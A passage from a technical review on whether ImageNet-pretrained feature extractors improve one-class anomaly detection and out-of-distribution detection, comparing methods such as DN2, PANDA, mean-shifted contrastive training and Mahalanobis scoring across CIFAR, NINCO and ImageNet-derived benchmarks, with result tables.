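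Image preparation matters at least as much. Xiao and colleagues enlarged the 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR images eightfold to suit the network. With the self-supervised network on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 80.7% when they repeated the nearest pixel and 92.6% when they used bicubic interpolation, which produces smoother images. A version of the network twice as wide scored only 87.2%, even though it classified ImageNet more accurately. It outputs 4,096 features per image, and 2,500 training images are too few to reliably estimate a covariance matrix for that many features.

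In a harder test, Xiao and colleagues treated all of CIFAR-10 as normal, without labels, and used CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. The self-supervised ImageNet features reached 81.7% and the supervised ones 70.4%. CSI, a detector that learns its features from the normal images by contrastive training and rotation prediction, reached 89.2%. With 50,000 normal images, learning features from them worked better than using pretrained ones.

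### Several normal classes at once

The one-class average includes many easy comparisons. Xiao and colleagues broke their CIFAR-10 result down by pairs of classes. With cats as the normal class, their detector averaged 87.4%. It scored 98.1% on ships and 97.9% on trucks, but 58.4% on dogs, not far above chance. With deer as the normal class, it scored 69.2% on horses.

Bergman and colleagues also reversed the usual test, treating nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal, without labels, and the tenth as anomalous. DN2's mean AUROC fell from 92.5% to 71.7%. The rotation-based detector they compared it with scored 61.7%, so pretrained features still helped.

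The hard pairs suggest why. When only cats are normal, most anomalies look nothing like the stored images. But when cats are the anomaly and the other nine classes are normal, the stored images include 5,000 dogs, and a cat whose features are close to those of any dog gets a low novelty score. Some researchers consider the test with nine normal classes more realistic, because normal data often contain many kinds of image. Bergman and colleagues think both situations occur in practice.

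### Adapting the features to the normal images

A frozen extractor makes no use of the normal images except as points of comparison. Fine-tuning on them could make the normal class more compact and leave anomalies further outside it. The obvious training objective, which Deep SVDD also uses, is the compactness loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{compact}}=\sum_{x}\lVert \phi(x)-c\rVert^2$$

Here φ(*x*) is the feature vector of a normal image *x*, and *c* is a fixed centre, typically the average of the initial features. A network can reduce the loss to zero by ignoring its input and outputting *c* for every image, including anomalies. The training data contain no anomalies, so the loss doesn't penalise this solution. Reiss and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. Detection can get worse well before complete collapse, as the network loses distinctions it learned from ImageNet.

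Deep SVDD removes the network's bias terms to prevent collapse, because these constants would let the network output *c* regardless of the image. Reiss and colleagues found that this added little. On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD scored within 0.2 points of whitening, a fixed rescaling of the features that needs no further training.

PANDA starts from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-152 and fine-tunes only its last two blocks of layers. Reiss and colleagues tried three ways to limit the damage:

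- Early stopping ends training after a fixed number of steps, equivalent to about 15 passes through the normal images on CIFAR-10.
- Sample-wise early stopping saves a copy of the network every five passes. For each copy, it divides the test image's distance from the centre by the average distance of the training images, and it uses the largest ratio as the novelty score. If an anomaly's ratio was 3 at first, 6 after some training and 1 after collapse, its score would be 6.
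- Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for ImageNet classification.

With the penalty, the loss becomes

$$L=L_{\mathrm{compact}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

where θ<sub>i</sub> is a weight's original value, θ<sub>i</sub>* is its current value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *F<sub>i</sub>* is the average squared gradient of the ImageNet loss with respect to that weight. It is large for weights that strongly affect ImageNet classification, so those weights move least.

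| Dataset | Frozen (DN2) | Early stopping | Sample-wise stopping | Elastic weight consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.1% | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 96.0% | 91.9% | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| Aerial photographs | 93.0% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 94.3% |

On images of cats and dogs, early stopping made the detector worse than the frozen network. Someone building a detector without anomalies to test on could not directly detect this. The elastic penalty avoided such losses but did not improve results on CIFAR-100.

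Most of the 3.7-point gain on CIFAR-10 can be achieved without fine-tuning. Reiss and Hoshen report 95.8% when comparing only the directions of the frozen features. In the supplement to *PANDA* (2021), Reiss and colleagues report 94.6% for whitened frozen features and 94.8% for fine-tuning only the last block. Frozen features can therefore perform better than they did in the original DN2 score.

### Why ordinary contrastive training fails here

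Contrastive training had produced the best detectors trained from scratch, so Reiss and Hoshen tried it on pretrained features. Detection got worse almost immediately. The contrastive loss pulls two altered copies of each image together and pushes different images apart, using the angle between their feature vectors, measured from the origin. In a pretrained feature space, the normal images all point in roughly the same direction. Training therefore mostly spread them out, which removed the compactness that makes anomalies stand out, and it did not bring the altered copies closer together.

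Their solution is to measure angles from the centre of the normal data instead. The mean-shifted contrastive loss uses the same formula as before, but replaces each vector with

$$\frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x)\rVert}-c$$

where *c* is now the average of the normalised training features from the original pretrained network.

For example, suppose two normal images have normalised features (0.98, 0.17) and (0.98, −0.17). Measured from the origin, they are 20 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.94, and the ordinary loss would push them apart. Subtracting their centre, (0.98, 0), leaves (0, 0.17) and (0, −0.17), which point in opposite directions. The angle between them is now as large as it can be, so training can mainly match the copies of each image.

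With a ResNet-152, the mean-shifted loss raised AUROC to 97.2% on CIFAR-10, 96.4% on CIFAR-100 and 99.3% on cats and dogs, compared with 96.2%, 94.1% and 97.3% for PANDA. It also helped on networks where PANDA gave little or no gain. On DenseNet, another convolutional network, frozen features scored 85.6% on CIFAR-10, PANDA 82.4% and the mean-shifted loss 95.7%. With a vision transformer, the corresponding scores were 95.7%, 95.8% and 98.6%. The frozen DenseNet features scored below the 90.1% reached by rotation prediction trained from scratch, so ImageNet pretraining alone doesn't guarantee an advantage.

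When nine CIFAR-10 classes were normal, the mean-shifted loss scored 85.3%. PANDA, which pulls all normal images towards a single centre, scored 78.5%, which was lower than the 80.4% from frozen features compared by direction. The mean-shifted loss still leads to collapse if training goes on long enough. Reiss and Hoshen stop after 25 passes through the data.

### When pretrained starting weights do harm

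CSI normally starts from random weights and reaches 94.3% on CIFAR-10. When Reiss and Hoshen started it from ImageNet weights, it reached only 89.5%. In the *PANDA* supplement, the mean AUROC of rotation prediction also fell, from 90.1% to 86.4%, with lower scores in nine of the ten classes.

Rotation prediction detects anomalies only if the network fails to predict their rotation. Reiss and colleagues illustrate this with deer as the normal class and horses as the anomaly. A network trained from scratch on deer may learn to judge the angle from the antlers, which doesn't work for horses. A pretrained network can also use more general clues, such as the position of the sky, that work for horses too, so it may miss the anomaly.

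Their measurements support this explanation. Starting from random weights, the network recognised the rotation of 94.0% of normal images and 51.6% of anomalous ones. Starting from ImageNet weights, it recognised 92.3% and 61.3%, so the gap the detector relies on shrank from 42 points to 31.

Reiss and Hoshen give the same explanation for CSI, which also uses rotation prediction. However, CSI's contrastive loss may have contributed, since they had shown that ordinary contrastive training degrades pretrained features. The comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

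CSI, trained from random weights without any outside images, scored 94.3%. This beat DN2's original 92.5%, but not the 95.8% that DN2 reaches when it compares only the directions of feature vectors. Pretraining has a much clearer advantage when training data are scarce. With 200 training images per CIFAR-10 class, CSI fell to 81.3%, while PANDA still reached 95.4%.

### One-class benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

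The results above are now mainly of historical interest, because recent detectors score close to the maximum on the standard CIFAR-10 test. In *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, Park, Seo and Kim (2025) trained two networks to reproduce the features of a frozen DINOv2 network on normal images. Their method treats a test image as anomalous when the reproduced features differ greatly from DINOv2's. It scored 99.3% on CIFAR-10, as did GeneralAD, a detector that learns to tell normal DINOv2 features from artificially distorted ones. GeneralAD also scored 98.4% on CIFAR-100.

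Scores are lower when the normal data are more varied. With half the classes normal at once, Park and colleagues' method scored 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.3% on CIFAR-100. On Fashion-MNIST, the best one-class score in their comparison was 95.2%, less than a point above DN2's 2020 result and below the 95.8% that rotation prediction reached without pretraining.

Researchers disagree on whether an extractor's ImageNet accuracy predicts how well it detects anomalies. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports that detection performance closely followed linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, with an R² of 0.91. Xiao and colleagues had found no such pattern among five self-supervised methods. The method with the highest ImageNet accuracy came third in their CIFAR-100 test, behind the method with the lowest.

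Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation*, question how well the standard tests represent other uses. People rarely photograph cars or animals upside down, and the best detectors trained from scratch use rotation to exploit this. Spacecraft have no fixed orientation, so Hermary and colleagues tested detectors on synthetic images of them, with ten types of satellite as normal and debris as the anomaly. A small classifier on frozen ImageNet features reached 77%, compared with 69% for a similar detector trained on the images themselves. Pretraining helped, but the result is well below those on everyday photographs, although Reiss and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that differences from ImageNet were not a problem in practice.

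Hermary and colleagues also describe a common practice that inflates scores, in which researchers measure AUROC on the test data throughout training and report the best value. In real use, there would be no labelled anomalies to show which point in training was best. A frozen extractor with a kNN score has no training run to pick from, so comparisons with methods scored this way tend to understate its relative performance.

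The one-class protocol is still in use. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) tests detectors on the ten CIFAR-10 problems and the twenty from CIFAR-100. Other work uses whole datasets as the normal data. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses frozen features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without labels and reports an average AUROC of 99.0% over nine pairs of datasets.

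## How much do they help a detector built on a labelled classifier?

Pretraining can improve a detector built on a labelled classifier by making the classifier more accurate and by supplying features that put unfamiliar images further from familiar ones. Researchers have found large average gains, but the gains vary greatly with the network, the detection score and the OOD data.

### Confidence scores with and without pretraining

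Hendrycks and colleagues tested pretraining with the simplest score, MSP. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels) as ID data. Their models were 40-layer Wide ResNets, convolutional networks with more channels in each layer than ordinary ResNets. They pretrained the networks for 100 passes through a copy of ImageNet-1K shrunk to the size of the ID images, then trained all the weights on the ID data, for 10 passes on CIFAR and 20 on Tiny ImageNet. They trained the comparison networks from random weights for 100 passes through the ID data.

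Each network was tested on eight kinds of OOD data. The table gives the AUROC (%), averaged over five runs, first with random initial weights and then with pretraining. The "similar photographs" are CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-100, and ImageNet-21K without the ImageNet-1K classes for Tiny ImageNet.

| OOD data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.2 → 96.7 | 48.8 → 96.5 | 49.4 → 67.4 |
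| Rademacher (two-valued) noise | 97.5 → 97.6 | 52.3 → 98.8 | 70.7 → 75.0 |
| Blobs | 94.7 → 97.2 | 85.9 → 89.6 | 76.2 → 69.5 |
| Textures | 88.3 → 93.7 | 73.5 → 79.7 | 68.7 → 72.4 |
| Street numbers | 91.8 → 95.7 | 74.5 → 79.6 | 86.6 → 89.1 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 87.4 → 91.0 | 74.1 → 74.6 | 76.8 → 74.6 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 88.7 → 93.7 | 70.5 → 70.9 | 73.2 → 71.6 |
| Similar photographs | 87.1 → 90.7 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 72.7 → 71.7 |
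| Mean | 91.5 → 94.5 | 69.4 → 83.1 | 71.8 → 73.9 |

On CIFAR-10 the gain is modest but fairly even. AUROC rose by between 3.6 and 5.4 points on every set of real photographs.

On CIFAR-100, the mean score rose by 13.7 points, and about 86% of that gain came from the two kinds of random noise. The networks trained from scratch did no better than chance on noise, and pretraining almost completely fixed this. On the other six kinds of OOD data, the mean rose only from 75.7% to 78.3%. The scores for scenes barely moved, and the one for CIFAR-10 fell slightly.

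On Tiny ImageNet, pretraining lowered the score for four of the eight kinds of OOD data, including both sets of scenes. The mean score rose only because of Gaussian noise. Without it, the mean is 75.0% when training from scratch and 74.8% with pretraining.

The Tiny ImageNet experiment also differed in its pretraining data, because Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 200 target classes from the ImageNet copy. The experiment shows that pretraining on 800 other ImageNet classes doesn't guarantee a better MSP detector, even when the target photographs come from the same collection. It can't establish whether pretraining helps mainly when it covers the ID classes in advance, because they didn't do a run with the 200 classes left in, and Tiny ImageNet also differs from CIFAR in image size, number of classes and length of fine-tuning. The CIFAR-100 results also count against so simple an explanation,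 because the pretraining data there kept all 1,000 classes, many of them similar to CIFAR-100's, and detection of scenes still hardly improved.

Pretraining cut the Tiny ImageNet classifier's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and how often it is right, from 8.5% to 4.2%. So pretraining can make confidence much more accurate on familiar images while barely improving its usefulness for detecting unfamiliar ones.

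### Vision transformers and near OOD

Pretraining had made no difference to the Wide ResNets with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, but one of the best-known results in its favour later came from the same pairing. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned all their weights on CIFAR-100. With a Mahalanobis score, their best network reached an AUROC of 96.2%, compared with about 85% for the best earlier method.

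The comparison covered several kinds of network, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K. One was BiT, a family of large ResNets designed for reuse on other tasks. Another was MLP-Mixer, which divides an image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but processes them with simpler layers.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
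| BiT, ResNet-101 of triple width | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision transformer with ResNet-50 layers | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K was not enough by itself to beat the earlier record, since the smaller BiT network scored below it. Higher accuracy did not guarantee better detection either. The larger BiT network classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the plain vision transformer, but its detection result was five points lower with the Mahalanobis score and eight points lower with MSP. Fort and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps vision transformers and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. However, they did not train any of these networks from scratch, so the rise from 85% to 96% combines the effects of pretraining, architecture and score.

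Labels during pretraining seem to have mattered too. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images with a method called DINO. They compared it with a label-pretrained one that they stopped early to match the DINO model's accuracy of about 89%. The Mahalanobis score reached 88.8% with DINO and 93.1% with label pretraining. However, Xiao and colleagues had found that self-supervised features did better than label-pretrained ones for one-class detection on CIFAR with frozen ResNets.

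Much of the gain depends on fine-tuning, which also greatly improved the Mahalanobis score for Ren and colleagues' vision transformer on the same pair of datasets. Fort and colleagues' two-dimensional map suggests why. In the pretrained features, sunflowers and turtles from CIFAR-100 already formed separate groups, but cars from CIFAR-10 did not get clearly higher novelty scores. After fine-tuning, the sunflower and turtle groups were more compact and the cars scored much higher.

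The frozen features contained most of the information needed to separate the datasets. Fort and colleagues trained a simple classifier on frozen features using the CIFAR-100 training set and ten labelled images of each CIFAR-10 class. Its AUROC was 95.7%, about the same as the fine-tuned network achieved without training on any CIFAR-10 images. A distance score on frozen features has no such examples from which to determine which differences matter. With a fine-tuned network, one image of each CIFAR-10 class was enough to reach 98.7%. This method, called outlier exposure, is useful when a system's builders have already collected some of the novelties they expect, such as contaminants found on earlier slides. These results apply only to novel classes included in the classifier's training.

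Even with an AUROC of 96%, the best network would have to wrongly flag 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 images to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. Some of the detector's errors come from the datasets themselves. The CIFAR-10 images that the detector rated most similar to CIFAR-100 included a fox labelled as a cat and vans that closely resembled CIFAR-100's buses. The researchers also reached about 96% when they sorted the two datasets by eye, in a version of the task that required remembering only CIFAR-10's ten classes. ImageNet-21K also contains many of the CIFAR classes, so the pretrained network had probably already learned to recognise much of what was supposed to be novel.

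### Accuracy or better features?

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) compared a wider range of networks on NINCO, the authors' hand-checked set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. Here ImageNet-1K is the ID data, so every classifier has trained on it, and the comparison shows what earlier pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K adds.

Seven of the networks come in versions with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The table shows their accuracy on ImageNet-1K and their FPR95 averaged over the 64 OOD classes, first without and then with that pretraining. All figures are percentages. The last column uses the score that worked best for each network. ViT, SwinV2 and DeiT3 are vision transformers, and the others are convolutional networks.

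| Network | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (384 pixels) | 81.1 → 86.0 | 69.5 → 51.9 | 68.1 → 36.9 | 60.0 → 27.5 | 57.1 → 27.5 |
| BiT | 78.0 → 82.3 | 78.8 → 67.8 | 82.9 → 63.2 | 83.5 → 50.0 | 64.1 → 40.7 |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6 → 86.3 | 69.9 → 51.1 | 72.2 → 40.0 | 63.9 → 62.8 | 60.0 → 37.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4 → 86.3 | 64.7 → 47.2 | 89.1 → 43.3 | 65.8 → 49.6 | 58.6 → 40.5 |
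| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.1 → 85.6 | 65.3 → 50.7 | 74.5 → 54.1 | 62.5 → 62.9 | 54.4 → 45.4 |
| DeiT3-B (384 pixels) | 85.1 → 86.7 | 67.3 → 61.8 | 87.6 → 56.3 | 64.0 → 53.9 | 56.9 → 47.7 |
| DeiT3-B (224 pixels) | 83.8 → 85.7 | 70.3 → 64.8 | 82.3 → 58.1 | 69.0 → 60.0 | 61.9 → 53.2 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that pretraining helped both by making the classifiers more accurate and by improving their features. Across all their networks, FPR95 for MSP generally fell as accuracy rose, and pretraining usually raised accuracy.

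Accuracy affects MSP because a classifier tends to be unsure about the ID images it gets wrong, so MSP treats many of them as novel. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured this with 56 ImageNet classifiers. MSP distinguished OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. For the kNN score, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%, so it depends much less on whether the classifier is right.

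These figures allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy contributes. The overall AUROC is an average of the two values, weighted by the share of ID images in each group. If both values stayed the same, moving 5% of the ID images from misclassified to correctly classified would raise MSP's AUROC by about 1.2 points. Pretraining raised ViT-B's accuracy by 4.9 points and its AUROC with MSP on NINCO by 5.8 points, from 81.4% to 87.2%. Most of that AUROC gain therefore probably didn't come from higher accuracy, although the two values used in the estimate come from different networks and OOD data. Similarly, pretraining raised EfficientNetV2-M's accuracy by only half a point but lowered its FPR95 with MSP by almost 15 points.

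Comparing the networks using the best score for each gives more direct evidence of better features. With those scores, FPR95 no longer followed accuracy. The networks trained only on ImageNet-1K all performed about equally well, and most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better. The pretrained BiT was less accurate than most of the networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, yet it had a lower FPR95 than any of them. Its best score was ViM, which combines the logits with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of variation in the ID data. Choosing the best score after seeing the results makes every network look better than it would in practice.

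Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-21K pretraining particularly benefits scores that use the features directly. This is clearest for ViT-B and BiT, whose FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score fell by more than 30 points. Averaged over the seven pairs, however, FPR95 fell only slightly more with the Mahalanobis score (from 67.0% to 52.4%) than with MSP (from 69.4% to 56.5%). It fell most with the energy score, which uses only logits (from 79.5% to 50.3%), partly because that score had performed so badly without pretraining. In each of the seven pretrained networks, the lowest FPR95 still came from a score that used the features.

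The Mahalanobis score barely changed for SwinV2-B and EfficientNetV2-M. For SwinV2-B, at least, the original score seems to make poor use of the pretrained features, since the normalisation in *Mahalanobis++* greatly improves detection with this network.

Even the best detector, the pretrained ViT-B with the Mahalanobis score, missed most images from some new classes. It accepted as in-distribution 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet-1K's sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which resemble its bagels. A vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K identified 92% of the same seals as fur seals. Pretraining can therefore teach a network to tell the two animals apart, but either fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K weakened that distinction or the Mahalanobis score didn't capture it.

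More pretraining data did not reliably lead to better detection. One version of EfficientNet-B7 was also trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, using labels predicted by another network. This raised its accuracy from 84.9% to 86.8%, but its best FPR95 across all detection scores worsened slightly, from 53.7% to 55.7%.

### How pretraining and fine-tuning settings change the result

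The seven pairs show that detection can differ greatly between networks pretrained on the same images. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) tests which training choices matter by evaluating 222 vision transformers that other researchers had trained with systematically varied settings. Some were trained only on ImageNet-1K, and others were first trained on ImageNet-21K. All finished with 20,000 training steps on ImageNet-1K at one of two learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights.

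Pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave the best results on NINCO, again with the Mahalanobis score. But FPR95 ranged from 28.5% to 52.3% among the pretrained transformers that divide images into 16-pixel patches. The networks pretrained without augmentation, the random alterations to training images that help a network generalise, had the worst results and were also less accurate.

Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training, had a large effect before fine-tuning and a much smaller one afterwards. Two of the networks had the same pretraining accuracy and the same settings apart from weight decay. Before fine-tuning, the one with more weight decay had an FPR95 of 46.0% on NINCO, and the other had 67.9%. Fine-tuning at the lower learning rate reduced these to 30.1% and 33.5%. Fine-tuning also improved the Mahalanobis score for every network pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

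ImageNet-21K features can still be useful without fine-tuning. A few of the networks reached about 40% before fine-tuning, better than any score from the networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. However, ImageNet-21K covers most of what is in the ID data, so the task was unusually easy for frozen features.

The Mahalanobis score usually worked better with the lower learning rate. For one network, FPR95 on NINCO was 29.4% at the lower rate and 33.4% at the higher one. On simple synthetic images, it was 0.5% at the lower rate and 56.7% at the higher one. The network's accuracy was 84.4% and 83.5%, a difference too small to suggest such a large gap in detection.

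The maximum-logit score, which treats an image as novel if its largest logit is low, generally worked better on NINCO with the opposite settings, namely less weight decay in pretraining and a higher learning rate in fine-tuning. With this score, one network's FPR95 was 43.5% at the higher learning rate and 49.7% at the lower one, while its Mahalanobis results were almost identical at both. Someone who compares only one version of each network could therefore be wrong about which score is better.

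Müller and Hein recommend starting with networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K with more weight decay, choosing the one with the highest pretraining accuracy, fine-tuning it at a low learning rate, and using the Mahalanobis score for detection. They suspect that weight decay organises the feature space in a way that suits this score and that small fine-tuning steps preserve the arrangement, but they did not test this directly. Their experiments used ImageNet-1K as the ID data, so the recommendation may not carry over to datasets such as a small set of medical images, where fine-tuning must change the features much more.

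### Training recipes can matter without any extra data

Published comparisons often change several things at once, since a pretrained network may have a newer architecture and a more elaborate training recipe as well as more training images. Krumpl and colleagues isolated the effect of the recipe by comparing 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet-1K. They tested each one with 21 detection scores on eight OOD datasets.

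Averaged over the scores and datasets, detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe. Many of the less accurate classifiers had trained on images altered to fool them, which makes a network harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. Above 76.2%, detection declined very slightly as accuracy rose. The rank correlation was only −0.08, where −1 would mean a perfectly consistent decline, so the result is better evidence that extra accuracy stopped helping than that it did much harm.

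Several recipes raise accuracy by making the training task harder. MixUp, for example, blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that such strong regularisation compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more. Detection performance fell most for scores that depend on the size of the logits or of particular activations.

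ReAct, for example, cuts off unusually large activations before computing the energy score. It worked very well on the original ResNet-50 but lost much of its advantage under newer training recipes, which change those activations. Scores based on distances or on broader statistics of the features were more stable. GRAM, which compares correlations among features at several layers with those seen in training, did only 1.7% worse on average than on the original network.

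Krumpl and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The kind of OOD data explained 34%, and the particular combination of classifier and score explained 21%, far more than either the classifier or the score alone. When they left out near OOD data, on which most scores struggled, the combination's share rose to 33%.

These results concern one architecture, although a smaller test with vision transformers gave similar findings. They also suggest caution about the matched pairs in the NINCO comparison, because the two versions of a network share an architecture but not necessarily a training recipe. Some of the apparent benefit of ImageNet-21K may therefore come from differences in the recipe. On several networks without pretraining, the energy score had a very high FPR95, up to 89.1%, which resembles the failures that Krumpl and colleagues traced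 to newer recipes.

For a classifier trained with an unusual or heavily regularised recipe, Krumpl and colleagues recommend the kNN score, GRAM or the relative Mahalanobis score, unless suitable OOD data is available for testing. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose narrowing the choice using only the trained classifier and its training data. They measure how tightly each class's features cluster around their mean and how closely the class means align with the last layer's weights. They then use a simple model to predict from these measurements which scores will be competitive.

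They fitted this model using one kind of convolutional network and tested it on another, with small images from CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet. Using the best score on the model's shortlist, instead of the strongest single score everywhere, reduced the average shortfall from the best available result by 55% to 80%. However, this comparison assumes the user picks the best score on the shortlist, and a user without OOD data would still have to decide which one that was.

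## Does the gain depend on what the extractor saw during pretraining?

Most tests of pretrained extractors use everyday photographs, and so do the collections used for pretraining. Part of a detector's apparent success may therefore come from classes that the extractor has already trained on. Three kinds of overlap can affect a result, and they bias it in different directions:

| Overlap between | Example | Likely effect on the measured result |
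|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and ID classes | CIFAR-100 is the ID data for a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains many of the same classes | Better than on a subject missing from the pretraining data |
| Pretraining data and OOD classes | Toasters are OOD for a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K, which has a toaster class | Better or worse, depending on the pretraining method and the score |
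| OOD test images and ID classes | With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, an OOD photograph labelled "sky" contains an aeroplane | Worse, especially for a network that recognises the aeroplane |

Overlap between pretraining data and ID classes tends to inflate a detector's results, because the extractor has already learned to group those classes, often from far more images than the target dataset contains. A system that sorts everyday photographs would have the same advantage in real use, so the result is misleading only if someone expects it to carry over to very different images, such as colon tissue. Few experiments isolate this effect, and the Tiny ImageNet test by Hendrycks and colleagues could not isolate it. Pretraining on a class also doesn't guarantee good detection. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024), detectors built on an ImageNet-1K encoder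 did worse on two ImageNet classes, crane and jeep, than on classes from CIFAR-10.

### OOD classes from the pretraining data

The ID classes, not the pretraining data, determine whether an image counts as OOD. The 2024 survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* makes this explicit for networks trained on web data. A toaster is therefore OOD for a classifier with no toaster class, even if the extractor trained on many toasters. That training might help detection by giving toasters a distinct place in feature space.

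Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, found that the answer depends on the kind of pretraining. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained a linear probe on the ID data. For OOD data, they used photographs of ImageNet's own classes, leaving out classes that matched the ID data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, ImageNet-30 supplied 13 classes, including acorns, nails and toasters, and ImageNet-20-O supplied 20. The photographs came from validation and test sets, so the networks had trained on the classes but not on these images.

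For comparison, Miyai and colleagues also used OOD images that look less like the pretraining data, including low-resolution scenes from LSUN and small photographs from CIFAR-10. The table gives each probe's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and its AUROC with MSP, both as percentages. BYOL, SwAV, MoCo v2, iBOT and DINO are self-supervised methods, and ViT-S is a small vision transformer.

| Network and pretraining | Accuracy | ImageNet-30 | ImageNet-20-O | LSUN | CIFAR-10 |
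|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 73.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 76.5 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 76.3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.9 | 49.2 | 53.9 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 75.7 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 73.9 | 75.7 |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 78.5 | 55.5 | 62.4 | 79.7 | 74.4 |
| ViT-S, DINO | 76.5 | 56.6 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 73.3 |

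The two self-supervised transformers classified CIFAR-100 more accurately than the supervised one and did better on the LSUN scenes. But on ImageNet-30 they scored more than 30 points lower and were not far above chance. ImageNet's classes were the easiest OOD data in the table for the supervised transformer.

Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how pretraining arranges the classes. Supervised pretraining pulls images of the same class together, so toasters form a compact group outside the regions that the probe assigns to the ID classes. Self-supervised pretraining has no labels, so the toasters can scatter across feature space, and some land well inside an ID region.

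A hypothetical two-class probe shows why scattering matters. Its confidence depends only on the difference between its two logits. If that difference is between −0.5 and 0.5 for every toaster, confidence never exceeds about 62%. If it ranges from −4 to 4, the average may still be zero, but confidence reaches 98% for some toasters, and MSP classifies them as ID.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A compact group could also lie entirely inside an ID region, and MSP would then miss every image in the group. Miyai and colleagues illustrate the scattering with a schematic diagram but don't measure it. They do show that the self-supervised networks gave many ImageNet photographs high confidence, which is the expected result of scattering.

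Image sharpness might also explain the results. The CIFAR and LSUN images were enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224, while the ImageNet photographs were never shrunk that far. A further test, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, helps to separate sharpness from class overlap. Its OOD data were wildlife photographs from iNaturalist and scenes from SUN. Both look like ImageNet photographs, but the versions used were meant to exclude ImageNet-1K's classes.

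SwAV trailed the supervised ResNet-50 by 14.7 points on ImageNet-30, but matched it on iNaturalist and was 1.2 points behind on SUN. BYOL's deficit shrank from 9.8 points on ImageNet-30 to 3.7 on iNaturalist and 1.5 on SUN. These results support the idea that class overlap contributes to the gap. MoCo v2 remained more than 11 points behind on both iNaturalist and SUN, so part of its deficit must have another cause.

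Other scores based on the probe did not reliably solve the problem. With the energy score, MoCo v2's AUROC on CIFAR-100 against ImageNet-30 fell to 34.9%, so OOD photographs were usually rated as more in-distribution than the actual ID images. DICE, which ignores the less important weights in the last layer, raised SwAV's AUROC to 96.7% but MoCo v2's only to 63.7%.

The advantage of supervised pretraining also depends on the classifier. When Miyai and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a three-layer classifier, the supervised ResNet-50 scored 72.2% on the same pair and SwAV 72.0%. Fine-tuning the whole network also narrowed the differences. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the four ResNets' scores on ImageNet-30 ranged from 69.4% to 95.8% with a linear probe and from 93.0% to 97.1% after fine-tuning. Miyai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning erases what the network had learned about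 the other ImageNet classes.

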